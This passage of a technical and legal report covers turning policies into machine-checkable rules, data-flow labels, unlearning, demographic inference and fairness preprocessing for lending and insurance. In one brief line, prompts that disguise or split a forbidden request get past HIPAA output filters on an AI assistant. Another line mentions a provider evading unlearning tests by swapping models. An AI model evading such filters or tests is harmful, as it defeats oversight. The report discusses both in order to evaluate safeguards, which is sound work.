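The pipeline usually found the right passage but filled in the form quite differently from the reviewers. A better model helped more with finding passages than with filling in the form. In a separate comparison, the best configuration found 94% of passages, but its overall match was only 0.39. The reviewers did not fully agree with each other either. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), their agreement was 0.83 on whether a passage contained a rule and 0.63 on whom the rule bound.

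Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026), in *PolicyKG*, tested translation on the real policies of a university, the Asian Institute of Technology. From 1,663 sentences, a keyword filter and a small language model extracted 443 rules. The model then rewrote the rules as logical formulas. "Students must register before classes begin" became

∀x (Student(x) → O(RegisterBefore(x, Classes)))

which means that for every x, if x is a student, x has an obligation (O) to register before classes. Ordinary code turned the formula into a check that flags any student whose record shows no registration.

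The model correctly classified 86.9% of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, compared with the 69.5% it would have scored by answering "obligation" every time. It recognised 94% of obligations but only 77% of prohibitions and 65% of permissions. It produced a valid formula for 351 rules, or 79%. The team tested the finished checks on 69 rules. Precision was 97.7%, so few of the positive results were wrong, but recall was 77.8%, so the checks missed more than a fifth of the positives they should have found. The team also wrote the reference answers, so an independent test might produce lower scores.

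Long and compound sentences caused most of the failures. Of the 92 rules without a formula, 66 had several clauses, bulleted lists, chains of "and" and "or", or too many words. One failed rule combined permission to join a waiting list, a duty to serve students in order, and an exception for email. Datla and colleagues had similar trouble with nested exceptions, references to other sections, and qualifiers that the model softened or dropped.

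Ambiguous verbs are another difficulty. "May" can grant permission or express a possibility, and in leases "shall" can also grant permission. When Kaewsawee and colleagues tried their classifier on 200 lease clauses, it classified "Tenant shall be entitled to" as a duty and missed nearly all the permissions. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.81 to 0.37. A company that buys a translation tool should therefore test it on its own documents.

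Waivers are also awkward, because they let someone set aside a rule that otherwise holds, as when a registrar waives a course prerequisite for hardship. PolicyKG records that one rule overrides another but leaves other software to apply the exception.

Better results are possible with simpler sentences and a check on meaning. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences about who may do what in a computer system. A language model filled in a template, and ordinary code converted it into rules. The rules were faithful to the original in 95.7% of cases, leaving 31 errors. The system then wrote every rule back into English and asked a model whether the source sentence stated it. This check flagged about 75 sentences for human review, including 26 of the 31 errors. If the reviewer corrected all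 26, five errors would remain.

Checking only whether rules are well formed is a much weaker test. An earlier system by the same group did this and caught 9.2% of deliberately planted errors, such as a rule that opened a patient's whole record when the policy sentence allowed access only to the medical identifier. The enforcement software may also be unable to apply a correctly translated rule. The program that Habib and colleagues used cannot evaluate conditions such as "after registration closes", so their strict setting omits every conditional permission, and the program refuses requests that depend on one.

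### Following the data through the pipeline

The insurer's rule depends on the label CLAIMS_HEALTH, which ordinary data processing can easily remove. An analyst might join the claims table to the customer table and save the result as "customer_profile". A year later, the marketing team might train a model on it without knowing where the columns came from. An access list would not stop them if they have permission to read customer profiles.

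Meta (2024), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, describes running into this problem. It had relied on access lists and on if-statements in its code, which engineers had to audit repeatedly as the code changed. It replaced many of them with Policy Zones, a system in which restrictions travel with the data. The principle, as Meta (2025) puts it in an account of its data warehouse, is that restrictions on derived data must be at least as strict as those on the sources. In terms of permitted purposes, this means taking the intersection:

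allowed(output) = allowed(source 1) ∩ allowed(source 2) ∩ …

If the insurer allows claims data to be used for claims and fraud, and customer data for claims, fraud and marketing, then a table that joins the two can be used only for claims and fraud. A marketing job that tries to read the joined table fails the check, whatever the table is called.

At Meta, a parser reads each database query to find which tables it uses and where it writes the result. A policy service compares the restrictions on those tables with the job's purpose, and the warehouse checks the service's signed approval before releasing data. Training jobs inherit the labels of their data and pass them on to the finished model, so a later job that retrains the model inherits them too. A separate post by Meta (2025) describes the lineage records used for this, which link each table to the training jobs that used it and the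 model versions they produced. Training starts only if every dataset is permitted for the stated purpose.

Blocking every violation on the first day would break existing systems, so a new rule starts in logging mode, which records violations without stopping them. Engineers resolve each violation by labelling the destination, cutting off the flow, or recording that the restricted data does not reach the output. They then switch the rule to enforcement.

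Strict propagation causes a problem that Meta calls label creep. One incidental use of restricted data can restrict everything derived from it, even a table that no longer reveals anything sensitive. Meta therefore lets engineers remove a label under controlled conditions, for instance after expert review. This is sensible, but it is also a weak point. If the insurer's marketing team asks to remove the label from a "loyalty segment" calculated partly from claims, a person has to judge whether the segment still reveals anyone's health.

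The system also works only if labels and declared purposes are truthful. If the insurer used a fraud model to target advertising without declaring that purpose, the model would still pass the training check. *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) argues that privacy rules need separate controls on where data goes and why a program uses it. Meta still uses physical separation for some programs whose data flows it cannot trace. It reports that Policy Zones examines tens of millions of flows a day, but not how often the system misses one.

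Some rules concern how data may be combined. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) enforces such rules by rewriting database queries before they run. Each rule names the source tables, an optional destination, a constraint, and what to do if the constraint fails, such as removing the offending row or cancelling the query. For example, a rule could remove any report row that draws on fewer than 10 customers. On a standard set of business queries, the fastest version of the method added less than 10% to running time in all but one case.

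However, the guarantee applies to one query at a time. Suppose the average claim cost is 500 euros for the 40 customers in a village and 480 euros for the 39 who are under 90. Both averages pass the rule, but anyone who sees both can calculate that the one customer aged 90 or over cost the insurer 40 × 500 − 39 × 480 = 1,280 euros.

The paper also gives a credit rule that cancels any query writing to the table of credit decisions if the query has read a column on a list of protected attributes. The rule would catch a column named "ethnicity_code" if it were listed, but it would miss the earlier example of a lender approving applicants by district unless someone had listed district too.

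### Deleting data a model has already learned from

Labels can prevent future uses, but a deletion rule may also affect existing models. If a customer asks the insurer to erase her records, removing them from the database does not change any model already trained on them. The right to erasure in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, covers personal data and does not mention trained models. Whether a model has to change therefore depends largely on whether someone could recover personal data from it.

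The surest remedy is to delete the records and retrain the model from scratch. This may take minutes for a small credit model, but retraining a large one after every request would be impractical.

Training on separate shards of the data reduces the work of retraining. The lender could divide its 1,000 records at random into 10 shards of 100, train a small model on each, and average their predictions. Deleting one person's record would then mean retraining one small model instead of all ten. The benefit shrinks quickly if requests arrive together, since 20 deletions would affect about nine of the ten shards on average. Each small model also has less data to learn from. A typical shard would contain only 40 people from group B, 16 of whom would repay, so the model's predictions for that group could be poor.

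Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model instead. An engineer estimates how the deleted records influenced the model's parameters and reverses the effect, or trains the model further until it responds to those records as it would to data it was not trained on. This takes less computation, but the result only resembles a model that was never trained on the deleted records.

These methods also differ in what an outsider can verify. With full or sharded retraining, an auditor can inspect the list of training records and repeat the training if the company kept its code and random settings. Approximate unlearning requires tests on the model itself. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides these into behavioural tests, which examine the model's outputs, and parametric tests, which examine its internal numbers. A behavioural test might check whether the model is more confident about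 the deleted customer than about similar people who were never in its training data. A negative result means only that this test found no trace. The survey also warns that the provider may be dishonest. Such a provider could submit one model for testing and use another.

Regulators sometimes order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Deleting the whole model removes the need to measure how well it has forgotten particular data, but the company still has to identify every model derived from that data, and it may be unable to do so without lineage records.

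### Fixed rules around the model

Other rules leave the model alone and control what happens before or after it produces a score. An eligibility rule can reject an applicant under 18 before the model runs, and an override can refuse a loan whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, however good the score. Such rules are easy to write and test. (A requirement on the score itself, for instance that it never falls as income rises, belongs in training.)

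Overrides can still change the disparities between groups. Suppose the affordability override turns down 30 of the 330 people the model approved in group A and 28 of the 140 in group B. Selection rates fall to 50% and 28%, and the impact ratio drops from 0.64 to 0.56 even though the model is the same. The lender therefore has to measure its final decisions as well as the model's.

A pipeline can enforce mandatory human review by letting an application move from "scored" to "refused" only if the file contains a review by an authorised employee. Summers and Wu describe the same arrangement for purchase orders that need a manager's approval. In a test of 1,000 attempted status changes, 30% of which broke the rules, their system blocked all the invalid changes and allowed the rest. But a database can check only that a review exists, so an employee who approves 200 refusals in an hour still satisfies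 the rule.

Regulation B entitles rejected credit applicants to the specific main reasons, and "your score was too low" is not enough. The lender can give the affordability override as the reason if that rule caused the rejection, but if the model's score did, the lender needs a separate method to work out which inputs lowered the score most. Software can block a refusal letter that contains no reason, but it can't verify from the letter that the stated reason was the real one.

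Fixed rules can also filter what a model writes. Datla and colleagues applied three rules from the HIPAA Privacy Rule to an AI assistant's answers, and violations fell from 34% to 5% over 60 prompts, as judged by another language model. Most of the prompts disguised the forbidden request or split it into parts, and these prompts led to nearly all the remaining violations.

### Why "reasonable" and "proportionate" resist encoding

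An engineer can easily write a rule that allows a practice if it is proportionate. To apply the rule, the program needs data on whether a particular practice is proportionate, and the database has none. The harm and the aims at stake in *CHEZ*, the case about electricity meters, have no common unit of measurement, and the next case will involve different harms and aims.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested how much formal logic helps with different kinds of policy. A language model extracted the facts of each case, and a logic program applied the rules. For airline baggage fees, three of the four models got 94% to 100% of answers right with this method, while none of the four exceeded 38% when given the policy as text. For a workplace conduct policy, the task was to classify situations as safe or unsafe, and accuracy was 93% to 97% with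 logic and 95% to 96% without it. Logic added nothing here because the difficult decision came earlier, when the model described the facts.

Precise terms do not guarantee success either. On income tax, the logic method was right only 31% of the time. All four models scored the same, which suggests that the error was in the shared translation of the tax rules, not in the reading of individual cases.

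Among the documents Datla and colleagues examined, the HIPAA rule had the highest share of testable rules and the AI Act had the lowest. The HIPAA rule contains many specific permissions and prohibitions. The AI Act's articles include the requirement that data be "sufficiently representative", which cannot be tested until someone specifies the population and the acceptable error.

When a policy uses an open term such as "no longer than necessary", a company can replace the term with a number, send each case to a person, or let a language model interpret the policy text at the time of the decision. A number is the easiest to enforce. An insurer might set its database to delete claims data automatically after 24 months, for example. But 24 months may be too long for a minor claim settled in a week and too short for an injury claim still in court.

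## Finding out who belongs to which group

A lender needs to know which group each applicant belongs to before it can check whether its approval gap is within the tolerance it chose, and many lenders don't know. European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion and other sensitive characteristics, and US credit rules forbid lenders to ask about race or sex for most loans. Lawmakers restricted this data because companies can use it to discriminate, though they can also use it to find discrimination.

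van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, gives the example of a government office that looks for fraud among students receiving grants. Its system uses each student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. None of these mentions ethnicity, but one of them could be a proxy for it, and the office can't find out without knowing the ethnicity of at least some students.

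### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

The GDPR prohibits, with exceptions, the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, so a European lender can usually measure gaps between sexes and age groups from data it already has. It could ask applicants for explicit consent to use their ethnicity, but van Bekkum points out that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. Consent is hardly free if an applicant fears she will be denied the loan for refusing.

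The original AI Act added an exception in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop such systems or market them under their own name. A bank that used another company's credit model was a "deployer" and did not qualify. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted Article 10(5) and inserted Article 4a. Its first paragraph keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems, who may process special-category data where this is strictly necessary for the bias checks that Article 10 requires. They must meet the same six conditions as before:

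1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. Technical limits restrict re-use of the data, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
3. Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the provider controls and documents their access.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
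5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. The provider's records explain why it strictly needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Synthetic data rarely remove the need for the exception because, as van Bekkum notes, a developer needs a real sample to generate representative artificial records. Under the deletion rule, a lender that wants to compare this year's decisions with last year's may have to collect the information again.

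Paragraph 2 is new and extends the permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. They must meet the same six conditions, and the processing must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Van Bekkum reads the old exception as covering only biases in the datasets used for development. Paragraph 2 is not limited to datasets, so a bank can apparently use it to check a model's decisions. It expressly does not require anyone to look for bias. Companies have been able to rely on Article 4a since 27 July 2026, well before the postponed duties in Article 10 take effect.

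### Whether the permission should be this wide

The Dutch dating app Breeze shows why some people wanted a wider exception. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded that Breeze was both allowed and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But dating apps are not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the old exception would not have let Breeze process the ethnicity data it needed. The European Union also gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits and licences. It adds that deployers can also cause bias, as a bank might if it used a sound model on applicants unlike those the model was built for.

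The EU's two data-protection bodies supported the extension in principle in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), partly because no list of high-risk systems can be complete. But they objected that the European Commission's draft had weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", and asked for limits on use outside high-risk systems. The final text restores strict necessity and lists the kinds of bias that qualify. "Fundamental rights" is still a broad term, and many companies could claim to meet that test.

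Digital-rights groups opposed the change. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that it violates the principle of collecting as little data as possible, and that sensitive data are only one of many tools against discrimination. The European AI & Society Fund's *Funders Briefing on EU Deregulation* (2026) warns that a company could gather data on religion or sexuality on the pretext of checking for bias, then use them to target people. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis with eight other organisations, adds that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also identifies an oversight gap, because systems outside the high-risk category are not subject to most of the Act's requirements.

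The gap is partial because the GDPR still applies, and the EDPB and EDPS stress that data-protection authorities can supervise this processing. Those authorities may not know where to look, though, since a company's justification stays in its own records. Perhaps few companies will use the permission at all, since testing is voluntary under paragraph 2 and a company that measures a disparity creates evidence that a claimant could use against it.

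### What US lenders may ask

Regulation B bans lenders from asking applicants which group they belong to, with a few exceptions. Even a lender that has this information may not normally consider it in any aspect of a credit transaction, according to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for bank examiners. The lender may use the data to measure a gap between groups, but not as an input to the model.

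The main exception is for mortgages. The CFPB's *ECOA Regulation B Final Rule* (2017) explains that Regulation B requires lenders to collect applicant information for certain loans secured on a home, and that Regulation C, which implements the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, requires many of them to collect and report similar information. A mortgage lender therefore has records of race, ethnicity and sex, while a car-loan or credit-card company usually has none. Mortgage borrowers also kept their federal protection against disparate impact, so other loans now have weaker federal rules as well as poorer data.

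Lenders may also collect the information for a self-test, under an exception that the Federal Reserve (2003) set out when it was responsible for Regulation B. The lender must tell applicants that answering is voluntary. If the lender corrects any likely violation it finds, the results are privileged, so regulators and claimants cannot obtain them. There is a separate exception for special-purpose credit programmes, which serve disadvantaged groups, but Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the CFPB's 2026 rule placed new prohibitions and conditions on these programmes.

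### Inferring group from surname and address

Lenders and regulators without records often estimate race and ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB has used the method to examine car lenders, and Meta uses it to check who sees certain advertisements. It combines census figures on the ethnic make-up of each surname with figures on where each group lives. For a person with surname s in area a, the probability of belonging to group g is

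P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × P(a | g) / Σₕ P(h | s) × P(a | h)

P(g | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group g. P(a | g) is the share of all members of group g who live in that area. The sum in the denominator covers every group h.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.0002 of all members of A and 0.0006 of all members of B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 0.0002 = 0.00012 for A and 0.4 × 0.0006 = 0.00024 for B. Dividing each product by their total, 0.00036, gives a probability of one third for A and two thirds for B, so B is more likely once her address is included, even though A was more likely from her surname alone.

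The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group. It also treats loan applicants as typical of their neighbourhood's population, which they may not be. In Europe, inferring a person's group does not avoid the GDPR either. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation counts as special-category data, and the same reasoning would apply to inferred ethnicity.

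### How inference errors distort a measured gap

One way to use these probabilities is to assign each person to a group if the probability passes a cut-off. With a cut-off of 80%, the applicant above would drop out of the analysis. A 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade body, found that an 80% cut-off identified fewer than a quarter of Black mortgage applicants. Another way is to count her as one third of a member of A and two thirds of a member of B. The analyst can also fit a line relating approval to the probability of being in B, then take the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

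The lending example shows how much the answers can differ. As before, 400 members of A and 100 of B live in the north of the city, and 200 of A and 300 of B live in the south. An analyst who knows only the district gives each northerner a 20% probability of being in B and each southerner a 60% probability. In both rows of the table, the lender approves 55% of A and 35% of B.

| What approval depends on | True gap | Assign north to A, south to B | Weight by probability | Fit a line |
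|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group only (55% of A and 35% of B in each district) | 20 points | 8 | 3.3 | 20 |
| District only (71% of the north and 23% of the south) | 20 points | 48 | 20 | 120 |

Weighting understates the gap in the first row because it averages members of A and B who live in the same district. It is accurate in the second row, where neighbours have equal chances. Assigning people to groups overstates the gap in the second row because it treats every southerner as a member of B, including 200 members of A who have the same low approval rate as their neighbours.

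Real lending probably lies between the two rows. Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues tested both approaches on mortgage applications in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), using location to infer race. Assigning people to groups by cut-off generally exaggerated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off, while weighting tended to understate it. A company could therefore choose whichever method made its disparity look smaller.

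Reporting a range is more honest. If approval falls with both actual membership of B and the inferred probability of membership, each with the other held constant, the true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the estimate from the fitted line. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues applied this reasoning to US tax audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, because the tax authority does not record race. They concluded that the authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. That range is wide, but even its lower end is a large disparity. The upper limit can be useless, as with the 120-point gap in the table, which is impossible.

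### Asking people, or asking someone else

A voluntary survey avoids having to guess which group people belong to, but its results depend on who answers. Suppose the lender surveys applicants after its decisions, and the response rate is 30% among rejected members of B and 60% for every other combination of group and decision. The survey would then contain 84 approved and 78 rejected members of B, an approval rate of 52%, and the measured gap between groups would be 3 percentage points instead of 20. Asking before the decision prevents the outcome from affecting who responds, but response rates may still differ if one group distrusts the lender more.

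The lender can survey a random sample of applicants instead of all of them. If the answers are complete, a sample of 1,000 would measure the gap to within about 6 points, and a sample of 10,000 to within about 2.

A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, may already hold the labels. It could match them to the lender's decisions and return only the number approved and rejected in each group. Statistics Netherlands supplied aggregate figures on students' migration background for an audit of the Dutch agency behind the student-grant example. Van Bekkum thinks the AI Act's exception leaves room for a provider to receive anonymised data this way, but not to set up a platform for sharing sensitive data.

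Encryption can reduce the trust required. Software on each applicant's device records their group as 1 for B or 0 for A, then splits that number into two random-looking parts that add up to it. The lender receives one part and an auditor the other. Each adds up its parts for the approved applicants, and the two totals add up to 140, the number approved in B. Neither learns any individual's group unless they collude. *Blind Justice* (2018), by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, extends this idea to training a model under a fairness constraint and checking it. The count is exact, but the method takes extra computing, and an independent auditor has to be found. It is unclear whether sending an unreadable part to an auditor would break Article 4a's ban on access by other parties.

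Noise protects people at the expense of precision. In randomised response, each applicant reports the true group with probability 75% and the other group with probability 25%, so no single report proves anything. If n people were approved and r of them report B, the estimated number of approved people in B is

(r − n/4) / (1/2)

With 470 approvals, the lender should expect about 187.5 reports of B, which gives an estimate of 2 × (187.5 − 117.5) = 140 approved applicants in B. But randomness in the reports adds an error to the estimated 20-point gap, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. With 100,000 applicants, the standard deviation would fall to 0.6 points.

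A trusted party that sees the true groups can add much less noise than is needed when nobody is trusted with the data, because it alters only the final counts. Random errors of about three people per count give nearly the same protection and add only 0.6 points of error, even with 1,000 applicants.

### Methods that need no group labels

Some researchers have tried to protect groups without identifying their members. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed minimising the highest average error that any group above a chosen size could have, whoever belongs to it. Ordinary training minimises a model's average error over everyone.

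The protection can be weak. The lender's model makes 166 mistakes, rejecting 108 good borrowers and approving 58 who default. In the worst case, a group of 400 would contain all 166, an error rate of 41.5%. The actual rate in B is 19%. For a group of 100, the worst case is 100%, so the guarantee offers no protection. Training might reduce these figures, but it could also concentrate on people whose records are wrong. Preethi Lahoti and colleagues raised that objection in 2020, and in their tests the worst-case method ranked people less accurately overall than ordinary training did.

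Limiting errors is also different from equalising approval rates. A lender that trained its model to limit errors would still need group labels, or estimates of them, to show a court or regulator how much its approval rates differed between groups.

### Why small and overlapping groups are hardest

Rates can be equal across broad groups but differ widely within them. Suppose a lender approves 60% of women and 40% of men in group A, and 40% of women and 60% of men in group B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 50% for A, for B, for women and for men, so checking each characteristic separately would miss the differences.

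Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few people in each group to measure rates reliably. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, with an average of 25 people each among 1,000 applicants. An approval rate of 35% measured on 25 people is uncertain by about 19 points either way. Even if every true rate were equal, a two-standard-deviation test on each combination would raise about two false alarms. If noise added for privacy changed a count by three people, the rate would shift by 12 points in a group of 25 but negligibly in a group of 400.

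Inference also works worst for rare groups. If 20 of 1,000 applicants belong to a group, a method that classifies 95% of members and 95% of non-members correctly will find 19 of the 20 but also wrongly label 49 others as members. If the lender approves 30% of the group and 50% of everyone else, the approval rate among people labelled as members will be about 44%, and the measured gap will be about 6 points instead of 20.

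Pooling decisions over several years would reduce the uncertainty, which halves when the number of people quadruples. But pooling works only if the model and the applicants stay much the same, and a European lender that has to delete its group labels after correcting a bias may have no labels from earlier years to pool.

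## Constraints applied to the data

Methods that alter the training data can't help a lender that has chosen the wrong outcome to predict, because they treat that outcome as the right one. Most of the checks that follow do the same.

### Choosing what to predict

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, studied a widely used commercial algorithm in US health care. The algorithm had the wrong target, because it scored patients by their predicted future costs as a stand-in for illness. A score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for extra care, and a score above the 55th prompted a review by the patient's doctor.

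Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Using cost as the target therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though sicker people generally cost more to treat. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

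An ordinary fairness check could easily have missed this. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was roughly calibrated for the outcome it predicted. Requiring demographic parity might have led the software to select more Black patients, but it would have picked those with the highest predicted costs, who were not necessarily the sickest.

Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the developer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to replace the target with one that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. Bias fell by 86% on one measure. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the original study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre. The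 developer's national data suggest that the hospital was not unusual, though other companies' products may behave differently.

A lender can make the same mistake if it wants to know who will repay but trains its model to predict who will never miss a payment. Suppose that 36 of the 360 people who repay in group A miss a payment along the way, as do 40 of the 160 who repay in group B, where fewer people have savings. A model that predicted missed payments perfectly would satisfy equalized odds by the lender's records, with a true-positive rate of 100% in both groups. But it would turn away 10% of the good borrowers in A and 25% of those in B. To discover this, the lender would have to compare its target with a second outcome, such as final repayment, as the health-care researchers did with costs and illness.

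### Reweighing

Even with a sound target, the training data may link the outcome to group membership. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe several ways to remove that link. Reweighing, the least intrusive, leaves every record as it is but changes how much the record counts in training. The weight is the share of the data that a combination of group and outcome would have if the two were unrelated, divided by its actual share:

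weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

In the lending example, 60% of applicants belong to A and 52% of all applicants would repay.

| Group and outcome | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 360 | 0.6 × 0.52 / 0.36 = 0.867 | 312 |
| A, defaults | 240 | 0.6 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 1.2 | 288 |
| B, repays | 160 | 0.4 × 0.52 / 0.16 = 1.3 | 208 |
| B, defaults | 240 | 0.4 × 0.48 / 0.24 = 0.8 | 192 |

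The weighted repayment rate is now 52% in both groups (312/600 and 208/400). In training, an error on a good borrower in B counts 1.3 times as much as before, while an error on a good borrower in A counts less.

Reweighing guarantees that group and outcome are unrelated in the weighted training data. It does not guarantee equal approval rates, because the model predicts from other variables, which may still differ between groups. Suppose that 400 people in A and 100 in B have high incomes, and that repayment depends only on income, with 76% of high earners and 28% of low earners repaying. Then 360 people in A and 160 in B repay, as before. After reweighing, the repayment rates in the training data are 72.9% for high earners and 31.3% for low earners. With or without the weights, a lender that approves anyone with a better than even chance of repaying will approve all the high earners and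 none of the low earners, which means 66.7% of A and 25% of B.

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also propose resampling the data to match the weighted counts. In the example, this means duplicating 48 good borrowers in B and 48 defaulters in A, and deleting 48 good borrowers in A and 48 defaulters in B. Uniform sampling picks these borrowers at random. Preferential sampling first ranks everyone by predicted chance of the good outcome, then duplicates or deletes the borderline cases, where discrimination is most likely to have affected the result.

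Kamiran and Calders tested the methods on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. They altered only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records. With a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by similar cases, preferential sampling cut the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners from 17.9 percentage points to 0.1. With a decision tree, the gap fell from 16.5 points to 3.3 and accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Reweighing and uniform sampling also reduced the gap, but with a worse trade-off between accuracy and equality. All the methods worked better with models that respond strongly to small changes in the data, such as decision trees.

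Reweighing has become a standard tool. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes it, and Amsterdam used it on a model for screening welfare applications. It is practical because the lender needs group labels only for past cases, not for new applicants. A US lender would still have to ask its lawyers whether weighting records by race counts as considering race in a credit transaction, which Regulation B forbids.

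### Relabelling

Relabelling, which Kamiran and Calders call massaging, changes the recorded outcomes themselves. To close the gap while keeping the total number of good outcomes the same, the lender has to change this many records in each group:

M = gap × n_A × n_B / n

In the lending example, M is 0.20 × 600 × 400 / 1,000 = 48. A preliminary model ranks the applicants by how likely they are to repay. The lender then relabels the 48 highest-ranked defaulters in B as repayers and the 48 lowest-ranked repayers in A as defaulters. Both groups again end up at 52%. This is the smallest number of label changes that can close the gap while keeping the total number of labelled repayers fixed.

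Changing the labels may make them false. If the original labels record actual repayment, a model that reproduced the altered ones perfectly would approve 48 people who default and reject 48 who would have repaid. A European provider would also struggle to reconcile deliberate errors with the AI Act, which requires data to be as free of errors as possible.

Relabelling is easier to defend when the labels are past human decisions, such as those of loan officers who turned down too many minority applicants, because correcting a biased decision can bring the record closer to the truth. But the preliminary model learned its ranking from the biased records, so it may pick the wrong people to correct. Kamiran and Calders mention a rival method that looks for people treated differently from similar people in the other group, and relabels until the records are consistent. They think the resulting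 data would probably be preferable legally, but doubt that it would make a better training set.

### Repairing the inputs

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, leave the outcomes alone and change the inputs. They start with a test of whether the inputs could support a model that fails the four-fifths rule. Suppose a model selects a share s of group B and 1.25s of group A, so that it just reaches the 0.8 threshold. Someone who guessed that every selected person belonged to A and every rejected person to B would be wrong about s of B and 1 − 1.25s of A. The average of the two error rates, known as the balanced error rate, is

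½ − s/8

A model with a lower impact ratio would allow even better guesses. So if nobody can guess group from the inputs with a balanced error below this figure, no model that selects at least a share s of B can fail the four-fifths rule. The lender selects 35% of B, so the figure is 45.6%. Guessing from district alone has a much lower balanced error of (33.3% + 25%)/2 = 29.2%, because it is wrong only about the 200 members of A who live in the south and the 100 members of B who live in the north. The inputs therefore fail the test, although a particular model that uses them might still pass the rule.

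Passing the test is less informative when the classifier that did the guessing is weak. Feldman and colleagues found that better classifiers detect more potential disparity, so data that passes with a weak classifier could fail with a stronger one.

To repair a numerical input, the method finds each person's rank within their own group and replaces the value with a compromise between the groups' values at that rank. The paper illustrates this with invented test scores. Women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. Everyone keeps their place within their group, but the score no longer reveals sex. A partial repair moves each value only some of the way:

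new value = (1 − λ) × original + λ × fully repaired

With λ = 0.5, the woman would get 687.5 and the man 562.5.

Repair reduced models' usefulness much more on some datasets than on others. The paper measures usefulness as one minus a model's balanced error in predicting the outcome, so 50% is no better than chance. On census income data, full repair reduced usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On German credit data, it fell from about 72% to 50%.

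The repair also treats each input separately, so combinations of inputs can still reveal the group. Suppose half of each group has a high income and half has a long employment history. In A, each person has both or neither, while in B, everyone has exactly one. Neither variable alone predicts group, so the repair would leave both unchanged, but together they identify every applicant's group.

New applicants' scores need the repair too, so the lender must know each applicant's group when it decides. Giving a man who scored 500 and a woman who scored 750 the same repaired score because of their sex looks a lot like disparate treatment. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge the tension and cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a case about firefighter promotions.

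Later work changes only the disadvantaged group's inputs. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) calculates how that group's data would have to be distributed for an existing model to treat the group better, then randomly alters members' inputs to match that distribution. The paper warns that this randomness may be impractical for loans, since a rejected applicant could apply again and get a different answer.

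### Learned representations

Richard Zemel and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach in *Learning Fair Representations* (2013). They replace each person's data with new numbers that keep what is useful for prediction but conceal the group. The numbers describe how closely the person resembles each of several prototypes, which are artificial typical cases that the method also learns, and they add up to 1 for each person. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities:

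L = a × L_group + b × L_data + c × L_outcome

L_group is the sum of the differences between the two groups' average resemblance to each prototype. L_data measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original data, and L_outcome measures the error in predicting the outcome. The developer chooses the weights a, b and c, and a larger a puts more emphasis on hiding group membership.

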